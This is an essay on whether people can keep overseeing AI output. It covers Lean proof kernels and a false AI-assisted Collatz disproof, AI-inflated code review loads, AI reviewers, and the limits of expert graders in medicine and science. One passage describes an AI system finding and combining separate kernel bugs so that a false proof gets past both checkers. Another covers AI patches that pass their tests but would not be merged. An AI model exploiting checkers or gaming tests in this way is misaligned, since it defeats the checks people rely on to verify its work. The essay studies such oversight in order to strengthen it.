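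It is harder to be sure that the kernel is correct. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about repeatedly halving numbers or tripling them and adding one. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel accepted the proof because of a bug, and that a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it because of a different bug. Lean's developers posted a fix for the kernel bug an hour after it was reported.

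Checking a proof with a second kernel is usually a strong safeguard. If two kernels each missed one false proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. But this calculation assumes that nobody is looking for a proof that gets past both. An AI system that searches for bugs could find one in each kernel and combine them, as the Collatz proof did, whether or not anyone intended it. The Lean manual therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends its strictest checks for them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

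Breitner's answer was con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote most of it under his close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that people still have to assume that standard set theory is consistent and that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program has no relevant bug. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, so that a compiler bug would have to occur in both compilers. The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so the argument is slightly circular. Still, a false Riemann proof would have to get past all these programs at once, and in November nobody had designed an attack on con-leche, which was only weeks old.

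### Results that people could check themselves

Mathematicians did not need Lean to check the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers and return the same number of results, each calculated by a polynomial. A determinant built from the function's rates of change shows whether it can be reversed close to a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial function reverses the original completely. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Fable, posted a counterexample on X, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces. It sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

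$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the function sends both (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) to (0, 2, 0), so it can't be reversed, because there is no way to tell which point to return to. A patient student can check all of this by hand. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. This is the most favourable case for human oversight, because people need almost no ability to check an answer that took great ability to find.

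Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. This traditional kind of review works well for a single celebrated result of readable length, but nine experts could not do the same for hundreds of papers, let alone 250,000 pages.

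OpenAI's December 2026 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture combines the two approaches. An internal model constructed "exotic" spheres, spaces that can be mapped onto the ordinary four-dimensional sphere by a continuous matching but not by a smooth one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers, with the main result proved in Lean. Mathematicians can therefore rely on Lean's kernel to check that result and read the papers for the ideas.

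The difficulty of a problem is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of checking its solution. Mathematicians failed to settle the Jacobian conjecture for generations, but its counterexample is easier to check than an ordinary research paper. Referees could not have checked the solution to the Riemann hypothesis without a proof assistant.

### Understanding, importance and volume

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues for formal proof as a method of scalable oversight. The kernel checks the long proof, and people only have to check that the short statement is the one they want. If this is right, there may never be a crossing date for correctness in areas where statements stay short, because a statement such as the Riemann hypothesis doesn't get harder to read as models get better at proving theorems.

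But mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), by a number theorist, tells students that understanding is the goal and that mathematics is not a race to be first. He was still delighted by the proof and looks forward to learning how it works.

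Progress on explaining the proof has been quick but incomplete. Two days after the release, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says the guide reduces the crucial bound to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, then gave a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from an estimate about primes, but did not derive the arithmetic bound that the estimate needs. After twelve days, people could follow how the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not why the bound holds.

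For some purposes that gap does not matter. Anyone who needs the Riemann hypothesis to prove something else can now use it. The gap matters more for choosing research directions, because someone who does not understand a proof cannot easily tell whether its methods would work elsewhere, whether a simpler route exists, or which problem to attempt next. These are fuzzy tasks that a kernel cannot grade, and mathematicians could lose the ability to grade AI work on them while still being certain that every theorem is true.

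The volume of papers is a more immediate strain. According to Friedman, OpenAI said its models worked for an average of three hours on each of the 722 results. A referee who spent one week on each paper would need nearly 14 years to read them all. Buzzard notes that three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted over a sign error.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their name, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Even so, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at previous editions.

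These rules ration referees' time and test whether somebody understands the work, but they don't check whether a theorem is true. Lean could take over that part of the referees' job. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers, so a conference could in principle require authors to submit formal proofs. Referees would still have to check that the formal statements match the papers and decide which results deserve a place. If submissions doubled, those two jobs could limit how many papers the conference can review, even if every proof was correct.

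### How much can people state formally?

Most existing mathematics could probably be written in Lean, since mathematicians already aim for statements precise enough to prove. Hales reports that a group at Meta had an AI system formalise large parts of 26 textbooks in May 2026, and that another project aims to translate all known mathematics. The main obstacles are practical. Areas such as the geometry behind the Hodge conjecture lack trusted definitions, and people have to check new ones. Size is also becoming a problem. De Moura knows of one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries with over a billion. He says the current way of running external kernels does not scale that far.

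Outside mathematics, formal statements cover less of what people care about. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes an ordinary web application written entirely in Lean, and concludes that the application can only partly be made correct by construction. Most of the work was plain engineering, with proofs of a few properties. A proof can guarantee that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something users want.

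In the sciences, a proof can show that a conclusion follows from a model of the world, but not that the model is accurate. Lean could verify every calculation in an argument that a diet lengthens life, but only evidence could support the argument's assumptions about human bodies. Fuzzy tasks such as business plans and literary criticism are even harder to check with proofs.

Mathematics also had a long head start. Lean was 13 years old when Alpöge released his proof, and volunteers had been building Mathlib for nine years, mostly for reasons unrelated to overseeing AI. If they had begun only when AI systems first became good at research mathematics, nobody would have had a trusted statement of the Riemann hypothesis to compare the proof with. AI has since made formal proofs much quicker to write, so another field could build its library faster, but its experts would still have to agree on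 the definitions, which is slow even in mathematics.

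## Software: more code than people can review

Few programs have a complete formal specification, so programmers usually have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. They rely instead on automated tests and review by colleagues. AI tools now produce code faster than those colleagues can read it.

### How code review works

Developers edit a copy of a program's code and save their edits in bundles called commits. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main version. Automated tests run the new code and check whether it produces the expected results. One or more colleagues read the change, comment on particular lines, and approve it or ask for revisions. Merged changes later reach users in a release. If a change causes harm, the team can revert it, which restores the earlier code.

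Review is also how colleagues learn about each other's work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer and shared ownership of the code among the goals of review, alongside finding defects. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Microsoft which concluded that reviews rarely find deep logical errors, and that their main value lies in sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. If that is right, a team that cuts back on review could lose shared knowledge without seeing many more bugs at first.

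### How time runs out before skill

Suppose a team can review 100 changes a week at an hour each, and its developers propose 90. AI tools then double the proposals to 180, while the reviewers' skill stays the same. If the reviewers still spend an hour on each change, the backlog grows by 80 changes a week and reaches eight weeks of work after ten weeks. If they review everything, the time per change falls from 60 minutes to 33. They could also review 100 changes properly and let the other 80 through unread, but a grader informativeness of 0.45 would then average 0.25 across all 180.

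Delays begin even before proposals exceed capacity, because changes arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where arrivals and review times are both random, a team that uses a share ρ of its capacity has on average

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

changes waiting or under review. That is 9 changes when developers propose 90 a week, and 99 when they propose 99. A 10% increase in proposals makes the queue eleven times as long, although on paper the team still has time for everything.

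In the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor merged work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. If reviewing code takes a tenth as long as writing it without AI, a colleague would need more than 2.4 hours to review such a day's work.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer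 had about twice as many changes to handle.

| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The total had grown so much that 21% of it was still about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals doubled. Each reviewer at this company seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of written criticism to give, and most of the extra code got silent approval, an AI review or both. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A silent approval can follow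 a careful reading, but each review covered more code and reviewers had less time for it.

Reviews also became slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall times recovered, but only because more changes bypassed close human review. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

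The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects never lead to a revert. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case for AI, since it paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new repositories.

Other evidence suggests that the strain on reviewers is common. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in mid-2026. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI, while 22% found it easier. 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Only 9% of invited developers took part, and people with complaints about reviewing may have been more likely to answer.

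*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* looked at open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the contributor had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For pull requests that did show signs of AI, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work already got less review than other people's before coding agents were in use, so AI explains only part of the difference.

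### From code written to software released

AI coding tools increase the amount of code written by more than the amount of software released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared over 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with similarly active developers a year earlier. It measured the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Together, these tools increased commits by an estimated 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

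They attribute the shrinking gains to the stages people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. In the two-task model used above for AI research, that value would limit the total gain to 26%, no matter how fast AI wrote code.

This could be good news for oversight, since it suggests that human steps still hold back what reaches users, but the number of releases doesn't show how closely anyone examined them. For the first two kinds of tool, the estimates imply nearly 11 times as many changed lines of code and 1.3 times as many releases. If these estimates are right, the average release contains about eight times as much changed code. AI also writes more verbose code than people do, so some of those lines only add reading time.

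Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in the use of new applications in their first three months. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests take little human time to run, but they can't replace reviewers because code that passes them may still not be good enough to accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a solution must pass. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three projects without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

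That estimate accounts for how strict the maintainers were. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, the share of AI patches that passed the tests was on average 24 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers accepted. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

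We can use these results to roughly estimate how informative the tests are. Suppose that 60 of 100 patches pass and that half of those deserve merging. When METR checked a small set of failed patches, it found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution for one of 27 problems, so perhaps one or two of the other 40 patches also deserve merging. The tests then accept about 95% of the good patches and 44% of the bad ones, for an informativeness of about 0.5. The tests are therefore useful, but they still leave a lot of work for the next reviewer.

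The AI models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and METR does not see the result as a basic limit on AI. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. A newer test, FrontierCode, suggests that the problem persists. Maintainers of 36 repositories turned their standards into detailed criteria for the test (Hyrax, 2026). In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met these criteria on 13.4% of the tasks in the hardest subset. Those tasks are unusually demanding, and later models may do better.

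Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works just as well.

Evidence on how many bugs AI-written code contains is mixed. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (Dubach) summarises Faros AI data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. If those are total counts, the number of bugs per pull request fell by nearly half. In Newman and colleagues' survey, however, 40% of developers said they saw subtly incorrect code more often than before AI, and 26% said less often. One developer described an AI-written fix to a mail program. It solved the immediate problem, but the team noticed only after merging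 it that it would have damaged how almost everyone viewed their mail.

Monperrus cites experiments in which GitHub's Copilot assistant produced known types of vulnerability at "non-trivial rates". The experiments are several years old, so we cannot infer from them how secure current agents' code is. They do show why passing ordinary tests is weak evidence of security. Such tests check whether a program does what it should, but rarely whether an attacker can make it do something else.

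### What AI reviewers catch

If people cannot read all the code, AI systems might read it for them. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to critique ChatGPT's code. People inserted bugs into code and then rated how well the model's critiques described them. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than it did alone.

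AI reviewers have since become common tools. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source repositories, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. In the original reviews, human reviewers had raised half of these bugs and missed the other half. Counting only its five most important comments on each change, the best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that humans had raised and 64.2% of those they had missed. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. A review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes.

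*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower figure, with the best systems detecting only about a third of the known defects in 174 changes. Differences between the tests help explain the gap. Pereira and colleagues tested older models on bugs that had mostly reached the finished code, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.4% of the comparable group in Yang and colleagues' test. *CR-Bench-v2* also found that helpful comments can make a poor reviewer look good. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

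AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Yang and colleagues describe cases where the AI reviewers relied on a misleading description of the change or overlooked how the rest of the program behaved. On 800 further changes from a company's private code, detection rates were up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source set. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set. Finding the others required knowledge of the project, checks in other files or a test run.

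These tests measure how much bad work an AI reviewer catches, but informativeness also depends on how often the reviewer objects to good work. Yang and colleagues' test does not show this, because every change in it contained a bug. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and somebody still has to decide which of them matter. If it made that many on good changes too, and a team blocked every change that drew a comment, the team would reject good and bad work alike and the informativeness of the reviews would be zero.

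People and AI reviewers catch different things. In the same study, people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while AI was better at finding severe bugs. Yang and colleagues calculate that the two together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They added the bugs Claude Opus 5 found to all those people had found without it, which assumes that people would read just as carefully with an AI review in front of them. They cite an experiment that casts doubt on this, in which AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to more minor issues but didn't help them find more serious ones or save them time.

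AI review has not yet solved the shortage of time either. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. But developers who used it did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume of code. This suggests that reviewers have so far used the time they saved to handle more code. It doesn't show that the tools are useless, because busy reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI.

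### What a stable revert rate can show

A stable revert rate is evidence about bugs that appear quickly, because if AI-written changes had been breaking the company's product within days on a large scale, its engineers would have had to undo many of them. He and colleagues also checked whether engineers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, and found no clear increase relative to new features.

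The rate depends on two things, however. Let *b* be the share of merged changes that are bad, and *d* the share of bad changes that the team notices and reverts. The revert rate is then

$$r=b\,d$$

If 2% of changes are bad and the team reverts half of those, *r* is 1%. If 4% are bad and the team reverts a quarter of them, *r* is still 1%, although three times as many bad changes stay in the program.

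There are good reasons why *d* might fall. People who know the code less well take longer to trace a fault to its source. A bad change is difficult to remove once other changes depend on it. AI also makes repairs quick to write, so teams may repair changes they would once have reverted. He and colleagues found that each developer's bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The data do not show whether the fixes addressed old bugs that AI finally gave people time for or new ones that AI had introduced.

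Growth also makes late failures look rarer. The company's pull request volume rose by roughly 9% a month, so if a bad change took six months to discover, its revert would be counted against about two-thirds more pull requests than when it was merged. For faults that surface this slowly, the revert rate would look about 40% lower even if the share of bad changes stayed constant.

A stable revert rate also doesn't show that human review was still useful. The rate might have stayed flat because AI reviewers caught bugs that people no longer caught, because AI-written code had improved, or because human review had never caught many serious bugs.

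### A cost problem or a loss of understanding

This can be read as a shortage of time that money can fix. At Claude Opus 5's price, reviewing 44 pull requests would cost about $130 per developer per month, while the company was already spending $856 per developer per month on the coding tool Claude Code. Monperrus goes further, arguing that agents should replace mandatory human review for routine changes, leaving people to handle risky ones and cases where the agents are unsure. He says people already approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval provides little assurance. The rise in silent approvals gives this claim some support. He acknowledges that a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and proposes using several different models.

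Organizations differ on whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code, while the Debian project's guidelines require a person to review every change.

People may be losing their understanding of the software, and extra reviewers may not restore it. Newman and colleagues found that 49% of developers more often encountered authors who could not explain their own changes, while 26% encountered them less often. One reviewer said that authors answer questions with "AI just did this and I left it like that." Many developers also saw fewer opportunities for mentoring. Scientific American reports concern that junior developers who rely too heavily on AI may struggle to understand the code they generate.

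But the survey does not show that review has broken down overall. Developers were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up their knowledge of the code. Nearly half said written descriptions of changes were missing necessary context less often than before, and only a fifth said this happened more often.

The evidence so far fits a shortage of time better than a loss of skill, since the people who still comment on code seem able to judge it. Spending more money can relieve that shortage for now. But AI reviewers do worst on bugs that require knowledge of the project, and reading colleagues' changes is one of the main ways people acquire that knowledge. A team that saves time by reading less may later be limited by skill instead, because fewer of its people can judge the cases that AI misses.

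A company could check for this without waiting for reverts by running Leike's planted-flaw test on its reviewers, or by measuring how long engineers take to diagnose a failure in code that only AI has reviewed. If either result worsened from one year to the next while the revert rate stayed flat, the company would know that it was losing oversight of its code as well as time.

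## Science and medicine: too few experts to grade the answers

Hospitals and laboratories that run short of reviewers often can't hire more. Only a few hundred people in the world may be qualified to grade a specialised answer in medicine or chemistry, and they already have other work. Software companies can hire more reviewers because most competent programmers can judge most code.

### Why expertise divides

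Scientific knowledge keeps growing, but people have no more time to learn it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones found that American inventors were becoming more specialised, working in larger teams and making their first inventions later in life. Specialising lets people learn a subject in more depth, but leaves fewer people able to judge any one answer.

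The shortage is worse for questions that cross specialities. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers spread evenly over 100 specialities, so that each speciality has 100 possible graders. If one researcher in twenty has also mastered a second speciality, there are 500 such people for 4,950 pairs of specialities. For a question that draws on two specialities chosen at random, there would be nobody qualified in both about nine times out of ten. In reality, researchers combine neighbouring specialities, so common pairs have more graders and unusual ones have even fewer. A language model is trained on text from all 100 specialities and can easily produce an answer that combines any two.

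The GPQA Diamond questions come from a larger test, *GPQA*, which David Rein and colleagues (2023) built to measure the gap between experts and skilled outsiders. People who had or were pursuing doctorates wrote four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A second expert in the same field answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Then people with similar training in other fields tried the questions, with free access to the web, and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

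The experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%. After a standard correction for guessing, the experts knew the answer about 53% of the time and the outsiders about 12%. Half an hour with a search engine did little to replace years of training. AI models passed the experts on these questions long ago, but the result still matters for oversight because it measures people's ability. Even the experts disagreed with the official answer on about a third of the questions, and on about a quarter after Rein and colleagues set aside mistakes that the experts later recognised.

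### Errors in the answer key

Test makers normally get their reference answers from experts, so a test can contain the experts' mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam is a 2025 collection of very hard questions from specialists in many subjects. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the reference answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used an AI agent to search the scientific literature and had human experts check a sample of the results.

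One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The reference answer was oganesson, an artificial element that chemists expect to be a reactive solid. Physicists have made only a handful of atoms of it. The exam's reviewers did not have to verify a question writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. A later review by the exam's makers found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers to biology, chemistry and health questions. That rate is lower, but still high for a test meant to measure AI at the limits of human knowledge.

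We can treat an answer key as a grader. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, and *m* the chance that a model's wrong answer to such a question happens to match the key. If wrong keys are unrelated to which questions a model finds hard, the key accepts a share 1 − *e* of right answers and *me* of wrong ones, so its informativeness is

$$1-e-me$$

With *e* = 0.29 and *m* = 0.5, this is about 0.57, so a real ten-point difference between two models shrinks to less than six points. A model that was always right would score only 71%. A model that repeated the question writers' mistakes could score higher, so near the top of the scale the model with the higher score may be less accurate.

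Humanity's Last Exam probably made this worse by keeping only questions that leading AI models got wrong. When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question is kept. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and that models correctly answer 80% of the rest. The filter keeps all the questions with wrong keys and a fifth of the others, so 21% of the final test has wrong keys. If models correctly answered 95% of the others, the share would be 51%. Filtering for difficulty therefore works less well as AI improves, unless several experts check each surviving question.

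### Diagnoses that most doctors could not reach

In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how it works. One language model plays five doctors, who rank the possible diagnoses, choose tests, look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, watch the costs and check for consistency. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to commit to a diagnosis. A second model holds the case file and supplies the results, inventing plausible ones for tests that the patient's real doctors never ordered. Physicians reviewed 508 of these replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, though none gave away the diagnosis.

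The hard cases came from a set of 304 diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of them, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Physicians without references correctly diagnosed 22%, according to the Korean news article *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On more typical cases from American emergency admission records, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

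These figures exaggerate the system's lead over actual hospital practice. The study compared the system with generalists, but 박 relays an objection from TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle cases this hard. The results also come from a simulation. Still, the objection supports the view that qualified graders are scarce. If only a specialist team can solve such a case, a generalist would struggle to judge an AI system's solution.

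MAI-DxO's answers were nevertheless easy to grade, because the journal had already published the correct diagnoses. An AI judge that could see the full case file scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Nori and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses for the 2025 version, half from the AI system and half from people, and disagreed with the judge on only five. They thought the judge had been too strict in four of those.

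A generalist without the published diagnosis might work out an answer and accept the AI system's diagnosis only if the two matched. Suppose that the AI system is right 83% of the time and the generalist 36% of the time, that their errors are unrelated, and that they never make the same mistake. The generalist would then accept 30% of the AI diagnoses and reject the other 70%, about three-quarters of which would be correct. This check would stop every wrong diagnosis, but it would also lose most of the benefit of the system's greater accuracy.

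A good doctor can do better than this, because recognising a diagnosis is often easier than thinking of it. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a case from the study. A patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. An ordinary GPT-5 model focused on nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had gastric bypass surgery and rarely ate fruit. It identified scurvy, which few doctors see, as a possible cause and confirmed it by ordering a vitamin C test whose result almost any doctor could read.

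A lack of specialists need not stop oversight when a quick test can confirm a diagnosis. But some diagnoses have no decisive test, and others need a risky one, such as a brain biopsy, so someone has to judge whether the AI system's tentative diagnosis justifies the risk. Microsoft has started clinical studies at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with real patients, whose correct diagnoses will not be known at the outset.

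epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science* with a result like Microsoft's. OpenAI's older o1 model outperformed physicians on several kinds of diagnostic task, including real emergency department cases.

### How often doctors miss errors in AI text

Doctors increasingly have to check AI-written notes, summaries and advice, usually without an answer key. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides this work into three steps: check that the cited sources exist and support the claims, check that the AI system interpreted them properly, and check that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. Ashoo, a physician, considers the first step straightforward and doubts that anyone has time for the third. A doctor who does all three has more or less repeated the work the AI system was supposed to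 save.

Ashoo draws on two experiments from 2026. In the first, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September, junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations (statements the model had made up), and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the stakes were higher. Even if the clinicians accepted every true statement, their informativeness as graders was at most 0.16.

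The second was a randomised trial in *NEJM AI* with physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Both groups received advice from a language model, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 76%, compared with 90% for the other group. If the errors lowered accuracy only in those three cases, accuracy there fell by about 28 points. The physicians could have checked the advice against standard medical resources.

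These participants were not specialists judging work in their own field, and greater expertise seems to help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers rated 19.8% of the images correctly, compared with 45.5% for the most experienced. But the most experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right. Expertise therefore reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, but did not remove it.

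Good writing can also hide a lack of substance. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a trial in which well-structured abstracts persuaded acute care doctors to act on fabricated findings. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that doctors also missed some AI errors in the papers patients take home.

Doctors can also fail as graders by ignoring good AI work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of the physicians with a language model and half without. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have asked it poor questions, so the trial does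 not prove that they saw good answers and rejected them. It does show that access to a more accurate model helps doctors little if they cannot tell when to rely on it. Among novices, access to AI can be harmful overall. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

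### When doctors disagree with one another

When expert graders disagree, it is hard to tell how good an AI system's answers are, or how good the graders are. OpenAI's HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, offers some of the most detailed evidence of such disagreement. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria that a good answer should meet. OpenAI then had several physicians separately judge whether answers met some of the most widely applicable criteria. Pairs of physicians agreed about 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the conversation's theme.

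On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time. If every such judgment has a true answer, and physicians err independently and equally often in both directions, these rates correspond to an informativeness of about 0.3 to 0.7 for a single physician. A physician at the upper end is a good grader, but one at the lower end is worse than the programmer in the earlier examples, whose informativeness was 0.45.

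Better case descriptions might reduce some of the disagreement among physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) finds that missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no clear difference. It also finds that physicians tend to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split over those in between. This could make advanced systems harder to oversee, because their remaining errors may be subtle enough to put most answers in that middle range.

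Physicians agree much more when their task is narrower. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, raters checked 1,876 AI responses for hallucinations and initially disagreed on only 81. Their kappa was 0.906, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The models were much weaker than today's, so their mistakes may have been easier to spot. Even answers that physicians have approved can need another check. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reused near-ideal answers from HealthBench in a later set of safety tests, but first had another physician review them to remove hidden errors.

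### How many doctors it would take

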